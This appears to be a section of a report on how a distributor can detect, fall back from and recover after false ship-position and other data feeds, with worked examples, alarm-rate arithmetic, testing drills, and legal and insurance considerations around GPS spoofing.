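The objection is a good one if the wait is two days, because few distributors will find that a third of their surges are false. A four-hour wait makes the cap an inexpensive safeguard. The cap also alerts staff to a false surge much sooner, since an order that reaches it goes straight to a person. An agent that works at night therefore needs either someone on call or a looser cap on goods that are costly to run out of.

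The typhoon study weakens the objection further, at least for short disruptions. Large emergency orders did not help the agents' supply chains even when the port closed. Joo and colleagues reran the formula in eight other settings, including one that doubled the cost of a shortage, and the best emergency order was always a quarter or half of the expected shortage. A moderate cap would have blocked few useful orders in those simulations. But in most of them the port closed for a few days at most, while the interference around Hormuz in 2026 lasted for months. A company facing a long closure may need to buy far more than usual.

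For such cases the distributor can set a higher emergency limit in advance. A named manager turns it on, it covers only the affected goods, and it expires after a few days unless the manager renews it. Before turning it on, the manager should confirm the crisis with the port authority or another source besides the feed that reported it. Otherwise someone could raise the limit by faking an emergency.

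## Falling back, recovering and testing

If the manager checks with the port authority and finds no emergency, the company's software may already have acted on false data. Suppose on Monday morning the ship-position feed shows the grocery distributor's prawn ship running three days late. At ten o'clock a planner calls the port, which has the ship on its own radar and expects it on Tuesday, as planned.

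### Working without the feed

The planner first isolates the feed. The software keeps recording the positions, because staff will need them to work out what happened, but it stops using them for decisions or training. Purchases and bookings that depend on the ship's arrival wait until someone confirms the date. Work that cannot wait moves to a *fallback mode*, a simpler way of operating that the distributor prepared in advance.

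| Doubtful feed | Fallback mode | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ship positions | The last schedule the port confirmed, updated by phone | Staff can call about a few ships but not hundreds |
| Sales | A fixed order, such as 100 cases a day | Stock runs down if demand has risen |
| Truck positions | Fixed routes, with a call from the driver at each stop | Longer trips, and no warning of delays between stops |
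| Forecasts | The last model that staff approved | It misses recent changes in demand |

Fallback modes get worse with time. With a fixed order of 100 cases a day and a reserve of 600, the distributor can sell 110 cases a day for 60 days. If demand has jumped to 150, the reserve lasts 12 days. Each fallback mode therefore needs a review deadline.

A fallback also has to work without whatever failed. In October 2025, JMIC (2025) reported interference in Middle Eastern waters that affected electronic charts, radar plotting aids, AIS, distress radio and other equipment that used GPS, Galileo and Russia's GLONASS. A crew that switched to a second satellite system might therefore have gained nothing. A distributor would make the same mistake if it printed its emergency order list from the stock database it had just stopped trusting.

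A ship's crew can fall back on navigating without satellites. Near land, an officer takes compass bearings of two landmarks and draws each as a line on the chart, and the ship is where the lines cross. Out of sight of land, the officer can estimate the position from speed, heading and time. A ship that sails at 14 knots for three hours covers 42 nautical miles, but an unnoticed current of one knot would put the estimate off by 3 nautical miles.

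Harding reported in November 2026 that international shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation because of the disruption around Hormuz. On 1 October, Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency had encouraged ship owners, ports and others to review their plans for working without GPS, and warned that many alternative technologies are unlikely to be available at scale soon, according to Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026).

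Crews were already supposed to have these skills. British guidance in *MGN 379 (M+F) Amendment 1* tells watchkeepers to check electronic positions by other methods, including non-electronic ones. A specialist quoted in The Mission to Seafarers' *Prepare for the unexpected* thought most watchkeepers were managing well, so the retraining does not prove that crews in general had lost them.

Most of the cost of losing satellite navigation may fall on land, where these skills are little help. Yachting Monthly reports that British government research from 2023 estimated a seven-day outage would cost the country's maritime industry £1.5 billion, including £1.31 billion for port operations and £183 million for shipping.

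Stopping everything is also expensive, and slowing down may be enough. During an earlier period of jamming in the Gulf, QatarEnergy reportedly halted only the night-time movements of its tankers near one port, according to The Maritime Executive's *Constant GPS Jamming Disrupts Navigation in Strait of Hormuz*. A decision to stop can also lead to a dispute about who pays. The law firm HFW describes one in the charter briefing of its *Going dark* series. A ship's master judged it unsafe to sail because of jamming and spoofing, although the charterers had ordered the ship to go. The dispute was about *off-hire*, time for which a charterer does not have to pay. HFW, which acted for the owners, considers the master's judgment reasonable. The distributor can avoid some of these disputes by agreeing with its carriers beforehand who may call a halt and who bears the cost.

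### Undoing what the software did

The planner noticed the problem at ten o'clock, but the positions may have been wrong for much longer. Staff therefore look for the last time an independent source matched the feed. If the port's radar last matched it at six on Sunday evening, every decision since then that used the feed is suspect, and staff can find those decisions in the decision log. They also have to trace the effects of those decisions, since a false arrival date may have changed an order that another program then used as demand. If a model was trained on the false positions, the company goes back to an earlier version.

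In this example, staff find five decisions. The deadlines are all on Monday.

| What the software did | Last chance to undo it | Cost if it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the ship's refrigerated truck another job | 10:30 | $900 |
| Released Tuesday's dock crew | 14:00 | $2,000 |
| Ordered $60,000 of replacement prawns | 17:00 | $36,000 |
| Told shops to expect a shortage | No fixed deadline | Shops may order extra |
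| Bought 20 cases locally at a high price | Too late | $400 |

Staff should start with the decision that will become irreversible soonest. If each correction takes 20 minutes and a clerk starts with the prawn order because it is the largest sum, the truck will leave before the clerk can stop it. Starting with the truck still leaves time to cancel the prawns. If the clerk can meet only one of two deadlines, the more expensive decision comes first. The message to the shops can wait an hour but not a week, because shops that expect a shortage have a reason to exaggerate their orders.

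### Bringing the feed back

A feed that looks normal again may still be wrong, so staff compare it with an independent source before they let the software use it. They might check the reported positions of randomly chosen ships in the affected area against port radar. If the feed were still wrong for one ship in five, ten ships would all match about 11% of the time, and twenty would all match about 1% of the time. Ground Control, a satellite communications company, similarly advises shipowners to have a procedure for validating their systems after interference.

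The distributor can restore the feed in stages. On 4 October 2025, Qatar ordered all vessels in its waters to stop navigating because of GPS failures. It let commercial vessels move again two days later, kept an evening ban on some other vessels, and lifted the last restrictions on 9 October, according to the collision briefing in HFW's *Going dark*. The distributor could first let planners see the restored positions, then let the software book dock crews, and finally let it make purchases automatically.

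Before that final stage, someone has to enter the work that staff did by hand. If staff ordered 100 cases of prawns a day by phone for three days and nobody recorded the orders, the inventory position will be 300 cases too low, and the software will order those cases again.

### Why false data is harder to notice than an outage

Four measures describe how well a company handled an incident.

- *Time to detection* runs from the first false reading to the moment someone doubts the feed. If the positions went wrong at two in the morning, the distributor took eight hours.
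- *Loss before detection* is the cost of decisions made in that time that nobody can undo. Here it is the $400 for the local prawns, provided staff reverse the rest.
- *False alarms* are warnings about readings that were correct. The company should count them per week, along with the staff time they take.
- *Time to recovery* runs from detection until normal work resumes on a verified feed. If that happens at ten on Wednesday, it is 48 hours.

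The distributor's input register listed an estimate of 48 hours in total for a false ship position. This incident took 56 hours, so the estimate needs to go up.

Outages are usually detected quickly because the screens go blank. In June 2017 the shipping line Maersk lost much of its computer network to NotPetya, malware that destroyed data on the machines it reached. Jim Hagemann Snabe, Maersk's chairman at the time, told the World Economic Forum in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Staff worked by hand meanwhile, and by his account volumes fell by only 20%. The attack still cost Maersk over $300 million, according to Russell's *The Maritime Cyber Threat is a Real Cause for Concern Today*.

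Snabe was describing his own company's recovery, so he had a reason to emphasize how well staff coped. But the case shows that a very large logistics company can keep most of its cargo moving without its usual systems. Its staff knew they had to improvise, whereas nobody improvises when data is false, because the software keeps working at full speed. Spoofing is likewise harder to notice than jamming because, as HFW notes, a spoofed position can look normal to the crew.

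A good fallback mode reduces the loss from an outage because most of that loss comes after detection. False data can cause much of its damage before anyone detects it, when the fallback mode is not yet in use. A company that has prepared only for outages may be unable to tell when to start its manual procedure, even if the procedure itself is excellent.

### Why most alarms are false

Automatic checks can shorten the time to detection, but their alarms are hard to interpret because false readings are rare. Suppose the distributor receives 10,000 readings a day, 10 of them false, and a detector catches 90% of the false readings but wrongly flags 1% of the true ones. Each day it raises 9 real alarms and about 100 false ones (1% of 9,990), so only about one alarm in 12 is real.

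Write *p* for the share of readings that are false, *d* for the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* for its false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

*p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

If each alarm took ten minutes to investigate, staff would spend about 18 hours a day on them. They would soon learn that most alarms are false, and might dismiss the real ones too.

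A second check with the same accuracy can solve most of this problem if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. The result depends on how the company combines the two checks.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share that are real | False readings missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 9 | 100 | 8% | 1 |
| Both checks must object | 8.1 | 1 | 89% | 1.9 |
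| Both must object, but the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 8.1 | 50 | 14% | 1.9 |
| Either check may object | 9.9 | 199 | 5% | 0.1 |

Raising an alarm only when both checks flag a reading reduces alarms from 109 a day to about 9, but misses nearly twice as many false readings. That suits routine decisions that staff can reverse. When releasing a valuable load, missing a false reading is far worse than making a ten-minute call, so a flag from either check should be enough to hold the load.

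The third row shows the result when the checks share a weakness, as two programs that analyse the same AIS broadcasts would. Comparing those broadcasts with port radar would be a better second check.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common false readings are. If a ship enters waters where 1,000 of 10,000 readings are false, the same single detector raises 900 real alarms and 90 false ones, so 91% are real. An official warning of interference should therefore change how staff respond to an alarm. The false readings also tend to come from the same ships at the same time. If the software groups alarms by ship and area, staff can investigate one incident instead of 900 alarms.

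### Testing before an incident

A company can measure how quickly it detects false data only in the incidents it eventually detects. If it found three false feeds last year, each within an hour, its average detection time looks excellent, but a fourth may still be running. Tests avoid this problem because the people who run them know which data is false.

The simplest test is to replay a past incident. Staff feed saved data into a copy of the software that cannot send orders or book trucks, then see when it raises an alarm and what it would have bought. The interference off Long Beach in January 2026 lasted about an hour, so replaying it would show whether the software reacts too quickly by reordering stock. Data from the months of interference around Hormuz would show whether the fallback modes keep working through a long disruption.

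Replays have two weaknesses. If staff adjusted the detector using the same incidents, a good result may show only that it recognizes those incidents. The saved data also does not change with the software's decisions. If the copy buys 500 extra cases on the second day, the stock record for the third day will not include them, so long replays need a simulation that updates the stock.

In a simulation, staff can also insert harmless errors for which they know the correct data. They might double a day's sales, place a ship inland or mark a load as delivered when no gate scan exists. They should also include missing data, since Amar's test software turned failed requests into orders for zero units. Staff must keep the inserted errors out of the live system and label them so that nobody trains a forecasting model on them.

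The number of errors in the test limits how precisely the company can estimate the detector's true detection rate. If the detector catches 18 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. If it catches 180 of 200, the range narrows to roughly 85% to 94%. Both ranges apply only to errors like the ones in the test.

A drill with the data feed switched off tests whether staff can work without it. For example, a distributor could pick a quiet day, turn off ship positions for four hours and have staff schedule deliveries from the port's records. The drill may show that the fallback mode needs more people than the company has. If 300 products need an order each day and a clerk takes three minutes over each, ordering by hand takes 15 hours of work. Using fixed order quantities that staff have already approved would reduce that time.

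Switching off a feed prepares staff for an outage, when everyone knows the data is missing. Staff also need to practise with data that is present but wrong. Tsipursky suggests such an exercise for ships in *A Bridge Crew's AI Alert Must Become a Judgment Drill*. An AI watchkeeping tool labels a nearby vessel as routine, an independent observation suggests otherwise, and a junior officer has to decide what to do. In a similar drill for logistics, a planner could be given one arrival date by the software and another by the port. The drill would measure how long the planner takes to question the software and whether they know who is allowed to stop the feed.

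### Legal duties in late 2026

Most security rules for logistics computers were written to deal with intruders. How far they cover false data depends largely on how they define an incident.

**The US Coast Guard's rule.** The US Coast Guard's *Cybersecurity in the Marine Transportation System* (2025) applies to American-flagged ships, port facilities and offshore facilities that need a security plan. It does not bind an inland warehouse or a foreign-flagged ship that carries the distributor's prawns. The duty to report incidents began in July 2025 and the deadline for staff training passed in January 2026, according to Maritime Magazines' *Washington Watch*. Owners have until 16 July 2027 to assess their systems and submit a cybersecurity plan. They must test that plan with two drills and one exercise each calendar year, and must also keep backups and test them frequently.

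An incident is reportable if it causes, or could reasonably cause, a substantial loss of "confidentiality, integrity, or availability". *Integrity* means that data is correct and nobody has altered it without permission, so an intruder who changes a cargo record can trigger the duty to report even if every computer keeps running. It is less clear whether a false satellite signal counts, because the definition does not mention one. The required passwords, encryption and separate networks would not stop such a signal either. But The Maritime Executive's *Understanding the Coast Guard's Cybersecurity Rule* lists the repeated jamming of an American ship's GPS in Shanghai among the incidents behind the rule, which suggests that interference was part of the concern. The rule is unlikely to help when a carrier's clerk gives a false departure time, because the clerk has not broken into anything.

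**International Maritime Organization (IMO) requirements.** A 2017 resolution from the IMO, the United Nations shipping agency, affirms that companies should address cyber risk in their mandatory safety management systems. The IMO's *Guidelines on Maritime Cyber Risk Management* (2026) give detailed recommendations, including response plans, backups and drills. They cover attacks, careless mistakes and information that is "corrupted, lost or compromised", but do not mention satellite navigation, jamming or spoofing. Barbados Maritime's *GPS Spoofing and Enhancing Cybersecurity* (2025) noted that the IMO had issued no guidelines devoted to GPS spoofing, although an IMO circular deals with warnings to ships about interference.

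The older international collision regulations of 1972 cover false positions more directly. They require a crew to use all available means to judge whether a collision is likely, and forbid assumptions based on "scanty" information. These duties apply regardless of who falsified the data or why. HFW concludes that jamming or spoofing could not be expected to reduce a ship's liability for a collision, because a court would ask why the crew was not relying on radar and a lookout.

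As adopted in 2022, the EU's NIS2 directive covers medium-sized and larger organizations in many sectors, including ports, shipping companies and food wholesalers, so a distributor in the EU may itself have to comply. The directive requires measures for handling incidents, keeping backups and continuing to operate in a crisis. Organizations must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The directive defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. That clearly includes records an intruder has altered, and "authenticity" arguably extends to a counterfeit signal. A false statement from a genuine supplier is harder to fit under the definition. NIS2 takes effect through national laws, so the distributor needs to check its own country's version.

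**Guidance on AI.** Official advice on AI deals with false data more explicitly, but it is voluntary. In 2025, IC3 published guidance on AI data security that covers both poisoned training data and protecting data from intruders. In December 2025, American, Australian and other agencies published principles for using AI in *operational technology*, the computers that control physical equipment. They recommend human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms, which can limit the harm from a wrong output whatever caused it.

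### How insurers treat spoofing losses

Policies for ships and their cargo typically cover collisions and groundings, but insurers increasingly invoke exclusions for cyber losses, according to Business Insurance's *Marine Risks Rise as GPS Jamming Spreads* (2025). The most common exclusion, LMA5403, covers losses from the use of a computer or other electronic system "as a means of inflicting harm". The insurance briefing in HFW's *Going dark* explains how this exclusion might apply to a ship that runs aground after spoofing.

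The insurer has to prove two things, one of which is that the spoofing contributed to the loss. This is a fairly low standard because the clause includes indirect causes, but showing that interference occurred before an accident is not enough. The tanker *Front Eagle* experienced spoofing several times before it collided with another tanker in June 2025, but HFW writes that the spoofing played no part in the collision.

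The insurer also has to prove that the sender of the signal intended harm, which is much harder when the sender is unknown. If a merchant ship runs aground after picking up a signal meant for drones, the exclusion may not apply and the insurer may have to pay. The Association of Average Adjusters, a body of marine claims specialists, suggested in 2025 that courts might presume intent to harm in a high-risk area unless someone showed otherwise. HFW expects English courts to be slow to accept that. The association itself stresses that intent to harm a particular ship may be impossible to prove, according to Mondaq's *Marine insurers face coverage uncertainty as GPS spoofing incidents rise*.

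Shipowners usually insure their liability to others through mutual associations called P&I clubs. The rules of the main group of clubs do not expressly exclude cyber losses, but they do exclude losses from war, terrorism and hostile acts by a state at war. Cover could therefore again depend on identifying who sent the false signal. Spoofing can also lead to a claim for the loss of the whole ship. In 2019 Iran seized the tanker *Stena Impero* after spoofing had reportedly led it into Iranian waters, and released it several months later. HFW argues that if the detention had lasted long enough, the owner might have been able to claim a *constructive total loss*, on the ground that it was unlikely to get the ship back.

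Some insurers may come to reward prevention. DNK, which insures Norwegian ships against war risks, gives a discount to customers who supplement GPS with a positioning service from Iridium's satellites. In *Insurers brace for mega-claims as jamming and spoofing incidents ramp up* (2026), RNTF said it knew of no other insurer taking such a step.

These policies would do little for the distributor in the Monday example. Its ship arrived safely with the prawns undamaged, and the loss came from what its software bought and cancelled. Standard cargo clauses also exclude losses caused by delay, even when an insured event caused the delay. The distributor should ask its insurer whether any policy pays for a bad order based on false data when nobody broke into its systems. If none does, that loss belongs in the input register at its full cost.
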